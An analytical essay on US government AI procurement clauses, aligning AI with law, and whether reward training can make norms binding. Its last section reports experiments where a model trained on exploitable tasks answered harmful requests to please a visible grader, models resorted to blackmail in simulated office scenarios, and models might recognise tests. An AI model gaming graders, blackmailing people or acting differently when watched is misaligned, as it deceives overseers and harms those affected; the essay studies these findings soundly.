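The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, has tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a revised draft on 17 June. The final version, dated 28 September, took effect on 19 October. The GSA changed how the clause treats neutrality with each new version, as shown by the March text, a comparison by Mondaq (2026) of the June and final versions, and the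 quotations in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Version | Required effort | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | "commercial efforts to ensure" | Be truthful, and be a neutral tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" |
| June draft | Ensure | Be truthful and neutral, with no partisan bias introduced through training data, fine-tuning, instructions or other settings |
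| Final clause | "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" | Prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity on factual questions, and acknowledge uncertainty |

The March draft omitted the executive order's exception for judgements that the user requests or can easily see. It also gave only one example of a dogma, which made the clause look partisan. The June draft was stricter because it required suppliers to guarantee neutrality, not just work towards it. In its comments on that draft, BSA, a software industry association, called implementing the principles "infeasible". No supplier can check every answer a model might give, so an absolute guarantee would have been hard to honour.

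The final clause requires effort rather than a particular result, so a supplier could comply and still deliver a model with a slant. To prove a breach, the government would need to show that the supplier had failed to take a reasonable step, such as testing its judges' choices for political bias. Records from post-training would be the best evidence. The standard is less clear for resellers, through which agencies often buy, because a company that only resells a model has no control over its training.

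The clause no longer makes neutrality an explicit duty of the supplier, but it still lets the government test for neutrality, without defining it. The government may test the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend its use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. Suppliers must also report within seven days any material changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or make answers less truthful.

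The executive order and M-26-04 also remain in force, so agencies must address the principles in their contracts. The clause still lets the government request documents about those principles.

### Objections from both directions

The final wording pleased many earlier critics. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the shorter version left less room for political misuse but feared an official could still use it to pressure a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but did not know what "unsolicited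 ideological content" meant. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had worked closely with those affected and that the changes made the duties clearer and more commercially workable.

Other critics think the government asks too little. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the goal of unbiased systems but objects that M-26-04 lets suppliers evaluate themselves and sets no minimum level of detail for their summary documents. Users' complaints may go only to the supplier, which has an interest in playing them down. The largest developers had already signed agreements, and agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable, so the rules could leave out many of the most important systems.

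Hickok's main example is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told OMB that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points, yet the government continued to expand its use. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, Hickok saw no sign of such repercussions. This account comes from one organisation and describes Grok's worst answers without measuring how often they occur. The case is still a good test of the government's neutrality rule, because enforcing the rule only against suppliers the government dislikes would be partisan.

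The government has a reasonable case for setting some rule. People of all political views pay for public services and depend on them, and a chatbot that favours one party could influence far more people than any single official. OMB also has a practical reason to be flexible about disclosure, since a reseller may be unable to get the information from the developer. That flexibility would be easier to defend if agencies had to run their own tests and publish the results.

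Suppliers also sell the same models to several governments. The final clause requires them to disclose whether they have configured a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A supplier that changes a model to comply with the EU's AI Act might therefore have to report the change to the US government. The change would still be lawful, but having to disclose it could give suppliers a reason to train separate versions or to train one model to follow their largest customer's norms.

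### May a supplier refuse its government customer?

The March draft would also restrict suppliers' ability to limit how the government uses their models. It would give the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would override the supplier's terms of service if the two conflicted.

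There were two exceptions to this. The parties to an individual order could agree to change the licence, but not the section on neutrality. And the ban on refusals did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. The second exception could have been very large, because post-training puts much of a model's tendency to refuse into its weights. A supplier could switch off a separate filter or rewrite its instructions to the model, but refusals trained into the model might remain.

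The draft appeared during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the Pentagon had issued an ultimatum demanding permission to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and after the dispute the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) adds that the government designated the company a supply chain risk and removed it from GSA's main list of approved suppliers. The article describes the March draft as an attempt to apply the Pentagon's demand to every AI supplier. This account is current as of March 2026.

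The government's position rests on democratic authority. Legislators and courts decide what the state may do, and voters can remove the officials who act for it but not a company's executives. If suppliers could add their own prohibitions, a few firms could block policies that an elected government had lawfully adopted. This resembles the concern about delegating public power to private parties. A refusal during an emergency could also put people in danger.

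A supplier can answer that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law has not yet adapted to the technology. The agency that wants to use the model usually decides first what is lawful, and a court may not review that decision for years, if ever. The supplier may also know that its model is too unreliable for a particular task, and a company is normally free to refuse to sell a service.

Both arguments are strong, but they apply best to different kinds of limit. A restriction based on evidence of errors resembles a manufacturer's safety warning, and an agency that ignored it could struggle to defend its decisions. A restriction based on the company's view of good policy has a weaker claim to bind an elected government, though the company can still decline the contract. Calling a company a supply chain risk because it declined seems much harder to justify than choosing another supplier, because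 the label may also cost the company business with other customers. Some limits are of both kinds, such as a ban on autonomous weapons based partly on unreliability and partly on ethics.

GSA pulled back from the broad licence in its June draft, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and none of the changes that Mondaq lists in the final version restores it. But the final clause still takes precedence over any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A supplier's limit therefore doesn't apply if it conflicts with a specific duty in the clause, such as the duty to let the government test the model. Other limits probably still apply. M-26-04 also seems to presuppose that suppliers have limits, because it requires agencies to ask for the policy that separates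 appropriate from inappropriate uses.

### Could the norms come from law?

If neither the supplier's policy nor the current administration's idea of neutrality has enough authority, developers could train models on law itself, as John Nay proposed in *Law Informs Code* (2022). Legislation and legal reasoning already turn vague social values into more precise directives, and Nay suggests using them to guide AI.

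*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes using law to give AI systems examples of good conduct to learn from, as well as to penalise them for breaking rules. Most people think of law only in the second role. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, and the only suitable room costs $1,000 because of a famous car race that day. The assistant could use contract law to work out what the person probably meant. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, the assistant would put the customer's interests above a commission for its developer.

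Boeglin argues that law has been tested in real disputes and that statutes and past cases give a model plenty to learn from. He also argues that, in a democracy, law has a better claim to public acceptance than any rival set of norms. This argument is particularly strong for public agencies, which already need legal authority for what they do. But he accepts that law does not cover every case. Hate speech is generally legal in the United States, for example, but a developer may still not want its model to produce it.

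Agency law would also need some adjustment for government use. If a benefit claimant asks an office's chatbot for advice, it is unclear whether the chatbot should be loyal to the claimant or the office. A human official owes both of them a correct application of the statute, a public-law duty that differs from a hotel agent's loyalty to a customer.

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small part of this idea with the French Penal Code. The researchers took 1,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and used a language model to sort them into five subjects: discrimination, confidential information, violence, fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people. The model being tested answered each prompt, criticised its answer in light of the relevant articles, and rewrote it. They compared this method with the critique and revision part of Constitutional AI, which ran for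 four rounds instead of one. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Original answers | After Constitutional AI | After the French articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% harmful | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% harmful | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% harmful | 29.5% | 21.8% |

The legal version did better with every model and took less than half the time. But it is hard to tell how much the law contributed, because the instruction for rewriting answers also told the model to exclude anything that might encourage harm, even in fiction, and to redirect the user kindly. A fair test would use the same instruction with and without the articles. Delage and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the full articles are necessary or naming the subject would be enough.

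The judges measured harmfulness, not legality. They were also supposed to mark an answer down if it became much less useful, but in every comparison the share of successful answers is exactly 100% minus the share that were still harmful, so the scores show no separate effect of usefulness. This matters to an agency because a chatbot that refuses to explain how benefit fraud rules work might be harmless and still fail the people it serves.

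The experiment also changed only the answers and involved no training. Others have used law in training. *Context Reasoner* (2025) first has a model learn from a stronger model's reasoning about US health privacy law, the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct conclusions about compliance. *Safety Compliance* (2025) applies a similar method to a small open model, using 1,684 generated cases on the AI Act and 1,012 on the GDPR. Half of the cases are for training and half for testing. Because both halves come from the same process, success on the test cases would be only limited evidence of how well the model would handle the disputes that real agencies face.

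Judging whether a described action is lawful is also different from acting lawfully. A model might explain the GDPR correctly and then copy a claimant's medical history into an email because a caseworker wanted a full summary. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents act lawfully by giving them innocent requests and checking whether the details they enter into software tools would break EU law. The results showed that current alignment methods do not make agents follow the law reliably. The benchmark tests only single steps, but many legal duties concern a sequence of steps, such as giving notice before stopping a payment.

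A convincing experiment would train a model on a body of law and compare how many violations it commits on tasks like these with the number committed by the same model without the legal training. It should also test the model on laws left out of the training, because statutes change after a model's release. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) uses a related design. It trains a model to follow written principles and holds back a separate legal set for testing.

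Even if training on law succeeded, people would still have to make choices about the legal material. Delage and colleagues selected the articles by hand and translated them into English. Someone training a government model would also have to decide which statutes and judgments to include, and what to do when courts disagree. Gilad Abiri's proposal for "public constitutional AI" would involve the public in drafting the principles, which could give people a say in choices that a supplier would otherwise make alone.

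### Can a reward teach a norm?

A more basic objection is that reward training cannot teach a model to treat any norm as binding. A caseworker who respects confidentiality rules out revealing a claimant's address, however much time it would save her. Sarma argues that systems trained on a single reward cannot do this, because the reward makes every value exchangeable for another. If accuracy earned 100 points, a model would abandon it for 101 points of user satisfaction. In Sarma's view, genuinely following a norm also requires the capacity to stop at a forbidden boundary, whatever the model would gain by continuing.

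Baum and colleagues make a related but more careful argument. They say a reward can represent a norm only as a price for breaking it, and training charges that price only when someone or something notices the violation. Let *g* be the reward that a violation would gain, *c* the penalty and *q* the probability of detection. On average, breaking the norm pays if

$$g>q\,c$$

Sarma's example works only if the gains can grow large enough. If user satisfaction can never add more than 10 points and an inaccurate answer always loses 100, no amount of satisfaction can make up for the inaccuracy. A single reward can therefore protect one value from another as long as the possible gains are limited. But if the judges notice only 5% of inaccuracies, the average penalty falls to 5 points, and misleading the user can increase the average reward. The judges would have to notice more than 10% to prevent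 this. A system that carries out long tasks may also encounter larger gains than it did in training.

Using a constraint instead of a penalty does not fully solve this. Safe RLHF, which Baum and colleagues discuss, treats harmlessness as a constraint, but its multiplier still weighs harm against reward, and the model has to meet the constraint only on average.

Some evidence suggests that models treat norms this way. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting flaws in the tasks. Before this training, the model answered 0.7% of harmful requests that it was supposed to refuse. Afterwards, it answered 29% of them when a visible grader rewarded answering. It wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse, but gave priority to the grader.

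But this doesn't prove that every model trained with rewards will behave like that. A finished model produces words according to probabilities fixed in training, without calculating a reward for each answer. Training might have made a forbidden answer so unlikely that no ordinary request would produce it. Baum and colleagues accept that something like a real constraint could form inside a model, but they argue that reward training does not select for it and that tests of behaviour cannot confirm it, since a model that behaves well might have recognised the test. Sarma makes the much stronger claim that no such system can ever be governed by norms. That claim depends on a definition of norm-following that outside observers could never confirm a system had met.

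Post-training also includes methods that don't use rewards. When a model learns by imitating example answers, nothing penalizes violations, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. In one set of simulated office scenarios, two older models resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Later models reportedly never did so after developers trained them on documents about their principles and on stories of ethical AI. This is encouraging, but these tests cannot rule out that the models behave differently elsewhere.

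Whether people can rely on a system matters more to a public agency than whether the system follows a norm in the philosophical sense. Baum and colleagues recommend making violations impossible when a norm is too important to trade off against other goals and its violations are easy to specify. A benefit office can do this for some duties, for example, by withholding medical files from a chatbot that doesn't need them and blocking any payment change that an official has not approved. These limits work even if the supplier trained the model poorly.

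Neutrality is different, because no program can list and block every slanted answer in advance. The office has to rely on training it did not control and on tests that sample a small part of the model's behaviour. A useful provision in GSA's March draft let the government test the system in the form its staff used, at any time, with questions the supplier would not see. An office could also have people of different political views review a random sample of real answers, with personal details removed. That would still require agreement on what neutrality means, but the office would at least know which answers its users were getting.
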